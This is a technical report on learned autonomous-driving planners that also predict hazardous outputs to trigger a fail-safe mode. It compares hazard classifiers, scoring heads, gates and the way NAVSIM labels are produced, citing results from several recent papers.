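# Predicting hazardous as well as desired outputs in learned driving planners to trigger a safe fallback

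## The 2018 proposal and the problem it addresses

A learned driving planner is a neural network that chooses the next movements of an automated vehicle. Engineers usually train it on recordings of people driving well. It learns very little about how drives go wrong, because crashes and departures from the road are rare in the recordings. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Shafaei, Kugele and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (2018) proposed that the planner also learn to predict bad outcomes, and that the vehicle switch to a fail-safe mode whenever the planner predicts one. They described the idea in half a page with one small diagram and did not test it.

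### What a learned planner takes in and puts out

Driving software is traditionally split into modules. Perception finds the lanes and other road users in the sensor data, prediction estimates where those road users will go, the planner decides where the vehicle should go, and a controller turns that decision into steering, throttle and braking. An "end-to-end" system uses one learned model for most of these steps. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, laser and radar scans, the vehicle's own state, maps and route commands among the possible inputs. Early systems output a steering command, while recent ones more often output a trajectory, a short series of future positions for the controller to follow.

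For example, *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner that Waymo, the self-driving car company, tried on a real car. Its network receives a stack of top-down images, each covering 80 by 80 metres. One image shows lanes, kerbs and stop signs. Others show the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route, the vehicle's own past positions, and nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians drawn as plain boxes. The network predicts where the vehicle should be a fifth of a second from now, then uses that position to predict the next, until it has ten positions covering two seconds of driving, each with a heading and a speed. A controller then works out the steering and braking. One pass takes 160 milliseconds, and the system starts again with new images as the car moves.

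Other planners work directly from camera images. *S2Planner* (2026) uses three front-facing cameras, along with the car's speed, acceleration, past positions and a driving command. It needs the command because the car may have to make different turns on different trips, even when its view of the junction is the same.

Whatever the format, the planner chooses lateral actions (keeping the lane, changing it, nudging sideways around an obstacle) and longitudinal ones (accelerating, holding speed, braking). A candidate action is one manoeuvre or short trajectory the planner could carry out next. Many current planners propose several candidates, and a second network, the scorer, picks one. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with two planners of this kind, DiffusionDrive, which proposes twenty trajectories per scene, and MeanFuser,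 which proposes eight. Each trajectory has eight points spread over four seconds. On the training scenes of NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates proposed trajectories in recorded traffic, 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's candidates and 8.4% of MeanFuser's failed the collision test, and similar shares left the drivable area. These figures cover all candidates, not just the ones the scorer picked, so they do not measure how often either system would crash, but they do show that a mechanism for rejecting actions would have bad candidates to reject.

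### Learning from recorded drivers

Nearly all of these planners learn by imitation: the model learns to reproduce what an expert driver did. The plainest form is behaviour cloning, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) treats as ordinary supervised learning. The data set consists of pairs, each with a recorded situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the driver took in it. Training adjusts the planner's weights $\theta$ so that its output $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ comes as close as possible to the driver's action over the whole data set:

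$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ penalizes the difference between the two. In ChauffeurNet it compares the predicted position, heading and speed with the recorded ones at each of the ten points.

This formula includes the driver's action but not the consequences of any other action. If $\ell$ is a simple distance, it gives the same value to a plan half a metre to the left of the recorded path as to one half a metre to the right, even when the left side is an empty lane and the right side is a cyclist. Eight years after the Munich paper, *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes imitation as showing a model what to copy, but not which nearby alternatives to reject as unsafe.

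The data cannot fill the gap because of who collects it and how. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out that companies and laboratories typically send out expert drivers in vehicles full of sensors, and that three widely used data sets (nuScenes, nuPlan and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset) contain only safe driving. Bansal and colleagues had about 26 million training examples, or some 60 days of continuous driving, with no real collisions, so the data gave the planner no example of what it most needs to avoid. Much of the recorded driving is also uneventful. Straight roads dominate the driving data sets, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), so a model that holds its current speed does nearly as well as possible on them.

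Waymo's tests suggest that a planner needs to learn about crashes as well as copy good driving. In simulation, a planner trained only by imitation did well at following lanes and stopping for signs and red lights. But when Bansal and colleagues gave it twenty variations of a street with a parked car, it hit the car in about half of them, and in some others it stopped behind the car and stayed there. In twenty further trials, they started the vehicle off-centre before a bend, and it never recovered. Guan and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that a small error takes the vehicle into a situation the expert never got into. The planner has no example to follow there, so its next error is larger, and the errors compound until the vehicle leaves its route or hits something.

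Bansal and colleagues responded by distorting recorded trajectories so that some ended in collisions or off the road, and by penalizing such outcomes during training. Zhang and colleagues also train on unsafe trajectories, but before the planner goes into use, they remove the branch of the network that learned to tell safe trajectories from unsafe ones. Both methods aim to make the planner commit fewer mistakes, but neither gives the moving vehicle a signal that a mistake is coming. The Munich proposal is meant to provide that signal.

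### From input to fail-safe mode

In a workshop paper at SAFECOMP 2018, a computer safety conference, Shafaei and colleagues discuss four situations that could cause problems for a manoeuvre planner. The fourth concerns training. They describe people as "innately optimistic" and suggest that this optimism may carry over into the training data, since engineers usually train networks to produce only the outputs they want. A network that also learned to produce unwanted outputs might be safer.

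The network takes the current driving situation as input. It has learned to predict lateral and longitudinal actions, as any planner does, and also outputs that could lead to negative outcomes, such as driving off the road or crashing. The vehicle carries on normally when the output is one of the ordinary actions, which are classed as positive, and enters the fail-safe mode when the output falls in a negative class.

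Suppose the vehicle comes up behind a van that is blocking half the lane while a motorcycle approaches from the other direction. An ordinary imitation planner, trained on many examples of drivers moving out around parked vans, will probably propose the same. The network in the 2018 design has ideally also been trained on examples of what happens when the gap is too small. It outputs "crash", and the vehicle slows down behind the van. The half-page proposal does not specify whether "crash" refers to the whole scene or to the particular move to the left.

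In this report, the gate is the rule for deciding, from a prediction, whether to carry out the candidate action or switch to the fallback, which is the fail-safe mode in the 2018 paper. Scorers in current planners instead rank the candidates and select the best one to execute, even if all of them are poor. The gate in the 2018 diagram uses no probability or threshold, so a negative class starts the fallback directly.

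The 2018 proposal says little about the fallback. It assumes that the action to take in the fail-safe mode "is known beforehand", and mentions slowing down, stopping and handing control to a human driver. It also leaves risk assessment out of scope. Engineers knew this general pattern well. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) classifies it as "safe fail", an established strategy in which a monitor detects that a component is going wrong and the system falls back to a more limited mode of operation, for example by telling the driver to take over.

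The paper proposes a different safeguard for each of its other cases. For a vehicle on unfamiliar roads, a statistical model of the training data checks every input and switches the vehicle to the fail-safe mode if the input is too unlike that data. For traffic rules that the network may not have learned, such as the side on which to overtake, a safety engineer writes an ontology (a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate), and software checks the network's inputs and outputs against its constraints. For unlikely but serious accidents, a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties) tries out bad actions in simulation to produce a list of dangerous situations to check against.

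In the diagrams for these safeguards, the check is a separate box before or after the network. The Case 4 diagram has no such box, because the network that plans the manoeuvre also raises the alarm. This keeps the design small, but if the network fails to detect the motorcycle, it is likely both to propose overtaking and to classify the move as safe. Shafaei and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, though their general advice partly addresses it. They write that no single technique is enough and recommend independent layers of monitoring, each covering one aspect of safety, so a negative output would be one of several alarms.

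### What the authors claim for it

They first argue that a system of this kind gives higher assurance that it has trained on rare and under-represented situations, and that it should therefore respond better when safety is at stake. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) had already warned in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of how machine learning fits the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases because they are rare. Nobody can train a class called "crash" without examples of crashes, so anyone building this design has to find some. But the assurance has to come from the data rather than the extra class, because a network trained on a dozen staged collisions would have the same architecture as one trained on a million varied ones.

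The second claim is that the system would generalise well to "other use cases", a phrase that might cover new roads, new vehicles or different tasks altogether. The stated reason is that the network learns good and bad outputs directly from data and needs no explicit specification, whereas the ontology requires an engineer to write down each constraint. This has some merit, because some parts of driving are hard to specify. Salay and colleagues ask what a specification for recognising a pedestrian would look like. They also point out that a training set used in place of a specification is necessarily incomplete, and that it is unclear how anyone could then show that the system always deals with a given hazard. Doing without a specification saves labour, but that is not in itself a reason to expect good performance on cases outside the data.

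The last claim is that the approach is easy to implement and to understand. The diagram takes only a minute to understand, but readers can't judge how easy the system is to implement, because the paper reports no experiment, data set or network design and doesn't explain how to decide which training examples count as negative. (The reinforcement-learning agent from the previous case could perhaps provide such labels, but the paper doesn't connect the two.) *Run-time safety monitoring framework for AI-based systems* describes a prototype that three of the four authors later built. The prototype monitors lane detection and object detection, which are perception tasks, rather than a manoeuvre planner.

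### Missed hazards and false alarms

Any version of the proposal needs a hazard classifier, a model that estimates whether a candidate action in a given scene leads to a bad outcome. When a gate uses these estimates to accept or reject actions, the system can make two kinds of error. It can let a hazardous action through, which is a missed hazard, or reject a safe one, which is a false alarm. False alarms are less obviously harmful than missed hazards, but they add up. A car that never moves misses no hazards, but, as Patrikar and colleagues remark, it is not driving competently.

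Reducing missed hazards usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Patrikar and colleagues asked a general-purpose vision-language model (which takes in images and text) to judge driving actions that people had already labelled. On its own, the model recognised 72% of the unsafe actions but also called 37% of the reasonable ones unsafe. When the researchers gave it similar cases from crash reports and ordinary drives, the share of reasonable actions it recognised as reasonable rose from 24% to 53%, but the share of unsafe actions it recognised fell from 72% to 50%.

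Percentages of actions can obscure how often false alarms would occur on the road, so *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports them by driving time. When its monitor gave one false alarm every two minutes, it missed about half of the collision episodes. When it caught 71 to 84% of them, it gave a false alarm every thirty seconds. These figures come from only 50 minutes of recorded driving, which is too little to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour, nearer to what a usable car would need.

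Shafaei and colleagues use "positive" to mean desired and "negative" to mean bad, and papers that train planners on unsafe trajectories, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, also call those trajectories negatives. Most work on detectors uses the terms the opposite way, because a positive is a case where the detector should go off. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), for instance, counts a robot's failed runs as positives and its successful runs as negatives. A "false positive" in that literature is therefore a false alarm, whereas a reader who carried over the 2018 usage would take it to mean a missed hazard, an output that looked desirable but was dangerous.

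## Choosing what the negative output refers to

The 2018 proposal defines negative outputs as ones that "could lead to negative outcomes such as driving off the road". That definition describes actions, such as moving left into the path of the motorcycle. But the examples that Shafaei and colleagues give, a crash and driving off the road, are outcomes, and many different actions can end in a crash. Their safeguard for unlikely accidents also fails to distinguish between actions. The reinforcement-learning agent rates each action in each situation, so its list could show that moving left is dangerous and waiting is safe. On the road, however, the software compares only the situation with the list, before the planner has chosen an action.

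Anyone who builds the system has to choose what the negative output refers to, and there are at least four options. They require different data and detect different hazards, and only one leaves the vehicle with a safe action to choose after an alarm.

### Four possible predictions

The most literal approach is to add hazardous outcomes as classes in the planner's own output. A planner that chooses among nine manoeuvres would gain two classes, "crash" and "off road". Its training data must include drives that ended in these outcomes, labelled with the outcome instead of the action. The planner can then recognise scenes that resemble those drives. But when "crash" scores highest, the network has not proposed an action, so the vehicle can only use the fallback.

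A scene score estimates $P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{scene})$, the probability that something goes wrong in a given kind of scene. Its data are the easiest to collect because each recorded scene only has to be labeled with whether a hazard followed. The score can identify scenes that are dangerous for almost any driver, such as a junction in thick fog. But it is the same for every candidate action, so it cannot help the vehicle choose between them.

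An action score estimates $P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action})$. It can catch a hazardous action in an otherwise ordinary scene, and the vehicle can still carry out any candidate action with a low score. The training data are harder to get because the classifier needs examples of actions that good drivers avoid, which engineers usually have to simulate or create by altering recorded trajectories.

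The remaining option is to predict whether this particular planner will fail in the current scene. Engineers define what counts as a failure, run the planner on scenes it did not train on, and train a second model to predict the failures. The second model can catch a recurring weakness, such as poor steering in low sun. Like the scene score, it offers no alternative action. A new version of the planner also needs new failure labels.

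### Why a scene score can miss a dangerous action

Suppose a car in the middle lane of a three-lane road comes up behind slowing traffic. In recordings of this kind of scene, drivers brake 95% of the time, with a hazard probability of 0.001, and hold their speed 5% of the time, with a hazard probability of 0.6. The scene score averages over what the drivers did:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{scene}) = 0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \approx 0.031$$

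A gate that rejects scores above 0.1 lets the car continue. But if the planner has chosen to hold speed, the true hazard is 0.6, nearly twenty times the score. The classifier correctly estimates the risk for a typical recorded driver, who nearly always brakes, but this planner doesn't brake. Lowering the limit to 0.03 would stop this planner, but it would also stop one that brakes, for which the hazard is only 0.001.

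More generally, with $\pi_{\text{rec}}(a \mid s)$ as the share of recorded drivers who take action $a$ in scene $s$,

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{rec}}(a \mid s)\, P(\text{hazard} \mid s, a).$$

Replacing the drivers' shares with the planner's own gives the probability that this planner will cause a hazard. The probability is 0.6 for a planner that always holds speed here and 0.001 for one that always brakes. A planner-specific prediction can reveal danger that the scene score misses, but it does not show what the car should do instead.

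For that, the classifier has to score the actions one by one. In the same scene, suppose that the left lane is clear and a lorry is driving alongside on the right. The hazard probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented, apart from the two already used):

| | Change left | Keep lane | Change right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerate | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Hold speed | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
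| Brake | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.3 |

With the same limit of 0.1, the gate rejects five of the nine actions, including the planner's choice. The car can still brake in its lane or move left, so it does not need the fallback. Now suppose a van pulls into the left lane and another vehicle follows too closely for the car to brake safely. If the lowest of the nine values is then 0.25, the gate rejects all nine actions and the fallback starts.

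The recordings in this example cover only two of the nine cells, because no driver changed lane or accelerated. Even those two could mislead, because the drivers who held their speed may have seen the traffic starting to move again when the cameras did not record it. The figure of 0.6 would then be too low for a planner that holds speed without that information. The grid is also coarse, since "brake" covers both a light touch and an emergency stop. This is one reason to score whole trajectories instead.

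### One softmax or separate outputs

Networks that choose one class from several usually end in a softmax, which converts a raw score $z_k$ for each class into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities in a softmax add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. This makes sense for choosing an action, because a driver cannot brake and accelerate at once. But a driver can hold speed and crash, since holding speed is an action and crashing is a possible result of it. If "hold speed" and "crash" are classes in one softmax, the label for that drive has to leave one of them out.

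Suppose the engineers label each drive in the example "crash" if a hazard followed, and otherwise label it with the driver's action. A perfectly trained network then gives 0.949 for braking, 0.020 for holding speed and 0.031 for a crash. The crash output is the same as the earlier scene score, and it doesn't show that nearly all of the risk comes from drivers who held speed. The network correctly chooses to brake, but it would have done so without the crash class. The crash class has the highest output only in scenes where crashes are more common than any single ordinary action.

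Engineers might therefore add more crash examples by repeating each one 100 times. This would raise the probability of a crash in this scene to 0.76 and lower that of braking to 0.23. The vehicle would then enter the fail-safe mode in a scene that 95% of drivers handled by braking. The added examples would change what the planner does, even though braking is as safe as before.

One way around this is to use a separate class for each pair of action and outcome. The network would then give 0.03 for "hold speed, crash" and 0.02 for "hold speed, no crash", and dividing 0.03 by their sum gives the correct hazard of 0.6. But for an action that drivers almost never take, both numbers are close to zero, so a tiny error in either can change the estimated hazard a lot.

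Separate output heads avoid the problem. A head is a small set of final layers that produces one kind of output from the shared network. One head can keep the softmax over actions, while another gives each action its own hazard probability through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. These probabilities need not add up to one, so all nine can be high at once, which is when the vehicle needs its fallback. Engineers can also add crash examples for the hazard head without changing the examples that train the action head, although the extra crashes would still inflate the hazard estimates. Because the two heads share most of the network, an error in the shared layers, such as failing to detect a motorcycle, can affect both.

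### Two classifiers from 2018

Two other groups trained networks that did part of this job in 2018, the same year as the Munich proposal. *Situation Assessment for Planning Lane Changes* (Scheel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network, developed at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, that continuously assesses whether a situation is suitable for moving into a given lane. Because the manoeuvre is fixed in advance, this score for the scene amounts to a score for a single action.

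The network receives the distances to four vehicles, the ones ahead and behind in the car's own lane and in the target lane. It is an LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier moments. An extended version also uses positions predicted up to ten seconds ahead by a simple model of how drivers follow the car in front.

Scheel and colleagues trained and tested it on recordings from two American motorways, with two sets of labels. In the first set, moments when a driver was changing lanes are suitable and the moments just before are unsuitable, assuming the driver was waiting for a gap. In the second, a situation is suitable if the car would stay at least one second away from both vehicles in the target lane for the next three seconds. The two sets agree on only about 75% of the moments they both cover. The basic network scored 88.8% on the drivers' behaviour and 83.1% on the gap rule,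 and the extended one scored 88.2% and 87.0%. These scores average the accuracy on suitable and unsuitable moments, so a network that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Neither set of labels records crashes, so the results show how well the network predicts gaps and drivers' choices but provide little evidence about accidents.

A negative answer here can rule out a lane change, and the car can usually stay in its lane. However, the network only advises a planner, and the design has no fallback for when staying in the lane is also dangerous.

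Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, instead predicted the failures of one particular driving model, which they had built at ETH Zurich. The model outputs a steering angle and a speed from front-camera video and the car's recent movements. A second network of nearly the same design classifies the coming two seconds as "safe" or "hazardous" for that model. If $A_t$ and $S_t$ are the human driver's steering angle and speed, and $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{S}_t$ are the model's, a failure at time $t$ means

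$$|A_t-\bar{A}_t| \geq T_a \quad\text{or}\quad |S_t-\bar{S}_t| \geq T_s,$$

where $T_a$ and $T_s$ are limits that the engineers choose. One such failure anywhere in the two seconds makes the label "hazardous", and the system is then supposed to alert a human driver.

Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 video sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on one part and the failure predictor on another, and kept the third for testing. The separation matters because a model makes unusually few errors on its own training data, so a predictor trained on those errors would underestimate how often the model fails on new data. They report that the failures can be predicted well enough to be useful.

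Their definition of failure doesn't closely match danger, though. A model that brakes earlier than the human did may count as failing, while a small steering error next to a cyclist may stay within the limit. When the predictor hands the driving over, it rejects the planner altogether for the next few seconds, and it cannot approve one of the planner's other options instead.

### Planners that score their candidates

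Many later planners use a design much closer to the grid, with trajectories in place of the nine manoeuvres. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that won a competition on the NAVSIM benchmark. Li, Wang and colleagues grouped 700,000 recorded four-second trajectories into up to 8,192 typical ones, all of which the planner scores in every scene. A softmax head estimates how close each trajectory is to what a human driver would do. Separate heads estimate whether it avoids an at-fault collision, stays on the drivable area, leaves enough time before a possible collision, makes progress and is comfortable. The labels for the separate heads come from simulating every typical trajectory in every training scene.

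To choose a trajectory $T_i$, the planner combines the head outputs $S_i$ into a cost:

$$-\big[w_1 \log S_i^{\text{human}} + w_2 \log S_i^{\text{collision}} + w_3 \log S_i^{\text{road}} + w_4 \log(5S_i^{\text{time}} + 2S_i^{\text{comfort}} + 5S_i^{\text{progress}})\big]$$

A high $S_i^{\text{collision}}$ means the trajectory probably avoids a collision. With the best weights, similarity to human driving (weighted by $w_1$) had much less influence than the rules.

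The Hydra-MDP experiments directly tested separate heads on NAVSIM, which combines its criteria into the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). The PDMS runs from 0 to 100 and falls to zero for a serious collision or for leaving the road. The planner scored 80.2 when trained to predict the PDMS itself and 83.0 with a separate head for each criterion. An earlier planner that only imitated drivers, with the same number of trajectories, scored 80.9, so predicting the overall score was no better than using no rules at all. Most of the gain from separate heads came from staying on the road (91.7% against 88.9%), while collision avoidance hardly changed. Tuning the weights raised the PDMS further, to 85.7.

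Hydra-MDP has nearly everything an action score needs, but it only ranks trajectories. It always carries out the one with the lowest cost, however hazardous that trajectory is. In the scene where the best action has a hazard of 0.25, a car that relies on ranking alone carries out that action. With a gate, the car carries out the best candidate only if its estimated hazard is below a limit, and otherwise starts the fallback.

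The extra rule requires scores that show how dangerous the best candidate is, as well as how the candidates rank. A scorer can rank perfectly without showing this, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Hydra-MDP's collision head learns from simulated outcomes and not just from comparisons, so its output could in principle feed a gate, once someone has checked that its probabilities match actual outcomes. The planner of Zhang and colleagues would be harder to adapt because they remove its safe-or-unsafe branch before use.

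*DA-WAM* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent scorer that adds a prediction of what each candidate would lead to. The planner proposes 32 trajectories and, for each one, computes a compact representation of the scene half a second ahead. The scorer then produces five separate estimates, much like Hydra-MDP's, and a sixth for overall quality. The planner carries out the trajectory with the highest overall quality. During training, the team defines a candidate as safe if its collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores all exceed 0.95, and trains the scorer to prefer safe candidates. The planner does not apply this threshold when driving, so it ranks candidates without rejecting any.

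It reached a PDMS of 93.7, and 89.2 on EPDMS, the extended version of the score in NAVSIM v2. The contribution of the separate futures is less clear. Before the final round of safety training, the version with a future for each candidate scored 93.46, against 93.31 with no future prediction and 92.81 with one future shared by all candidates. But the shared version was slightly better at avoiding collisions (99.02 against 98.88) and scored lower overall mainly because it made less progress. Recordings also show only what followed the action the driver took, so Zhong and colleagues could compare a predicted future with real footage only for the candidate closest to the driver's path, not the dangerous alternatives.

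Scoring more candidates adds very little time because the network processes the images once and scores the candidates in parallel. One pass took about 38 milliseconds with a single candidate, 37 with 32 and 43 with 128. Closed-loop driving, where the car's actions affect what happens next, was harder. DA-WAM succeeded on 24.66% of routes in Bench2Drive, a set of short closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator.

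A critic can also respond to a hazard by changing the action. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CriticVLA, in which a vision-language model first produces a rough trajectory. The same model then writes six true-or-false warnings about it, covering collisions, speed, direction, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. It suggests a change, such as slowing from 1.4 metres per second to a stop, and produces a new trajectory. The Bosch team trained it on 12.9 million trajectories, about 2 million from the model itself and the rest from distorted versions of good driving.

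These warnings are close to what the 2018 paper describes, since each predicts a particular kind of trouble for a particular plan. But CriticVLA always carries out the rewritten trajectory; it doesn't reject or rank plans, or stop the car when a warning is "true". In the recommended version, the critic doesn't check the rewritten trajectory either. On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, the success rate was 70.6% without the critic and 73.33% with it. On 44 routes, the hardest from each type of scenario, it rose from 61.36% to 72.73%. A second rewrite raised it to 75.00% and a third lowered it to 70.45%, although each of these last two changes amounts to only one or two routes.

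Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how good the rewritten trajectory will be, under assumptions about the critic. For a rough trajectory that matches one in the training set, the bound is

$$Q(\text{new}) \geq \beta\, Q^* + (1-\beta)\, Q(\text{rough}),$$

where $Q$ measures quality, $Q^*$ is the best possible value and $\beta$ is the share of the gap that the critic closes. They estimate $\beta$ at about 0.1. If the best possible value is 1 and the rough trajectory is worth 0.2, the bound guarantees only 0.28, and it weakens as the trajectory moves away from the training examples. A critic can therefore satisfy the bound and still leave the car with a plan that a gate ought to reject.

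DriveSTA gives some idea of how often a ranking picks a bad trajectory when better ones are available. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains six separate heads to score 64 candidates. As in the PDMS, the planner multiplies the collision and road estimates by a weighted average of the estimates for progress, time to collision and comfort, and picks the candidate with the highest result. The team created training examples by smoothly bending recorded trajectories and simulating the results. About 49% of the trajectories they kept from real scenes scored 100 and 34% scored zero, so the training data included many failures.

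The full planner, which refines its candidates before scoring them, reached a PDMS of 95.14. An earlier stage without refinement reached 94.76, while the best candidate in each scene averaged 99.75, so a very good option was nearly always available but the scorer did not always select it. The planner's choice scored zero in 1.86% of the 12,146 test scenes, or about 226. The scorers also worked best on the kind of candidates they had trained with. The earlier stage's scorer chose better among unrefined trajectories (94.42 against 93.86), and the later stage's scorer chose better among refined ones (94.72 against 93.53). An action score can therefore depend on the planner that supplies the actions, even though its definition does not mention the planner.

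DriveSTA ranks trajectories without rejecting any, and adding a gate to its existing scores would not necessarily prevent those 226 failures. It carried out the trajectory with the highest predicted score, so a gate that used the same score would stop the car only if that score was low. If the scorer had failed to account for a cyclist and rated a collision course as safe, the gate would not stop the car.

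## Labelling actions as safe or hazardous

To train an action score, engineers need to know whether each candidate action leads to a bad outcome. A recording shows this only for the action the driver took. If the driver waited behind a van, for example, nobody can be sure whether an approaching motorcycle would have braked had the car pulled out. Engineers have to infer labels for the other actions, and a classifier trained on those labels also learns the errors in them.

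### Scoring by rules in replayed traffic

Many NAVSIM planners learn from labels that a program produces by simulating each candidate in the recorded scene and checking the result against rules. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out the rules of NAVSIM v2. The simulated car follows the candidate for four seconds and receives nine sub-scores between 0 and 1, which combine into the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score:

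$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The four factors in front of the fraction are penalties, and the fraction is a weighted average. The table applies the formula, with invented values, to two candidates in the scene with the van. In one, the car stops well short of the van, and in the other it passes on the inside with two wheels on an empty pavement.

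| Sub-score | Weight | Stop behind the van | Pass over the pavement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NC: causes no collision | penalty | 1 | 1 |
| DAC: stays on the drivable area | penalty | 1 | 0 |
| DDC: does not drive against the traffic | penalty | 1 | 1 |
| TLC: does not run a red light | penalty | 1 | 1 |
| EP: progress, relative to a safe reference planner | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| TTC: keeps enough time before a possible collision | 5 | 1 | 1 |
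| LK: does not stay off the lane centre for over 2 seconds | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| HC: moves smoothly, given the car's recent motion | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EC: agrees with the plan made a moment earlier | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| EPDMS | | 0.81 | 0 |

The pavement candidate has the higher average, but one zero penalty makes its whole score zero. A third candidate that pulls out and hits the motorcycle also scores zero. If the label records only whether EPDMS is zero, the classifier cannot learn that the third candidate is far worse than the pavement candidate.

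The same label also misses some crashes. According to *MORE* (2026), NAVSIM gives a softer penalty for hitting a static object, setting NC to 0.5, so a car that drives into a barrier can still score above zero. Zhang and colleagues would leave out that trajectory because they collect those with a score of zero as negatives. A higher cut-off, however, also penalizes caution. *SimScale* (2026), which describes a pipeline for simulated training data, uses a cut-off of 0.8 for altered trajectories. For expert examples, it requires perfect results on everything except progress, which must exceed 0.5. Stopping behind the van scores 0.81, which passes the cut-off for altered trajectories, but it fails the requirements for expert examples even though it isn't dangerous.

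Keeping the sub-scores as separate labels avoids most of this and lets engineers decide later how serious each failure is. They still have to combine the sub-scores for each trajectory before averaging, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* notes. If one trajectory in ten leaves the road and the same one hits a cyclist, both sub-scores average 0.9. Multiplying these averages gives 0.81, even though nine of the ten trajectories avoided both failures.

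Replay introduces its own errors. In the first version of NAVSIM, all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If a candidate merges ahead of a vehicle whose driver would have slowed slightly, the replayed vehicle keeps its speed and hits the car, so a normal merge may count as a crash. Replay can also make a hazardous candidate look safe. If a cyclist in the recording swerved because the human driver edged forward, the replayed cyclist swerves for every candidate, including one that would have hit a cyclist who rode straight on. Cao and colleagues let vehicles react through a simple model of how drivers follow the car in front, but their pedestrians still follow the recording.

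The rules can also wrongly penalize the human driver. Cao and colleagues show a scene in which a truck hid a green traffic light and the data set recorded it as red. In another, a driver safely takes a tight turn past a stationary car but fails the time-to-collision test. To avoid penalizing such driving, they add a filter that gives the planner's trajectory full marks on any sub-score where the human driver scores zero. They acknowledge that the filter could hide real failures, since people also drive badly.

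The filter has a much larger effect when a program uses it to write training labels. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the labels for GTRS, a planner that builds on Hydra-MDP and chooses among 16,384 trajectories. If the human driver fails a sub-score in a scene, the filter gives all 16,384 trajectories a pass on it. In about 11% of the 103,288 training scenes, this erased a difference between trajectories that had passed and those that had failed. Most of those scenes involved lane keeping. The filter erased differences in the traffic-light labels in 1,099 scenes, the driving-direction labels in 490 and the collision labels in only five. A classifier of crashes would therefore lose very little, but one that also covers red lights would lose more.

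The planner had learned from the altered labels. On test scenes where the filter had fired for lane keeping, the planner's lane-keeping head ranked a passing candidate above a failing one about 71% of the time, against 98% on comparable scenes (both medians). When Guo and colleagues trained the planner a little further, this rate was 11 to 13 percentage points higher with the original labels than with the altered ones, so the altered labels explain at least part of the gap. The overall EPDMS did not clearly change.

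The labels depend on the processor used to compute them. On a newer Intel processor, the same code did not fully reproduce the published labels for any of 4,992 scenes, and in the median scene about half of the values differed. The cause was a numerical library that used different routines on different processors. Forcing the library to use the older routine made 4,991 scenes match.

Some evidence supports using the rules' average score to compare planners. Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners with a reduced version of EPDMS and compared the results with closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator. The correlation was 0.83 when they scored only the original scenes and 0.89 when they added artificial views from nearby positions. However, each label applies to one candidate in one scene, so errors that cancel out in an average over thousands of scenes remain in the training data.

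### Comparison with passive driving

*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels a road user's behaviour by comparing its danger with that of continuing in the same lane at constant speed. It calculates a danger score from indicators such as the time to a possible collision and the gap to the vehicle ahead. $GT_i$ is the score for what road user $i$ actually did, $FE_i$ is the score for the passive alternative, and $d_i = GT_i - FE_i$ is the difference. If $d_i$ is greater than a threshold $\delta$, the behaviour added to the danger and is labelled "unsafe". If $d_i$ is below $-\delta$, the behaviour reduced the danger and is labelled "safe". Anything in between is "neutral".

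For example, if a driver brakes for a queue and lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, then $d_i$ is −0.7 and the braking is labelled safe. If another driver accelerates and raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6, then $d_i$ is 0.3, and the acceleration is labelled unsafe when the threshold $\delta$ is 0.2 and neutral when it is 0.4.

Stoler and colleagues set $\delta$ so that the three classes are roughly equal in size. About a third of behaviour is therefore labelled unsafe, even in recordings of careful drivers, and the same acceleration could be labelled unsafe in one data set and neutral in another. This suits their purpose, which is to train a network that helps generate realistic dangerous traffic. A gate needs a label that means the same thing everywhere, so its engineers would have to set $\delta$ by an outside standard, such as how often behaviour with a given $d_i$ leads to a crash.

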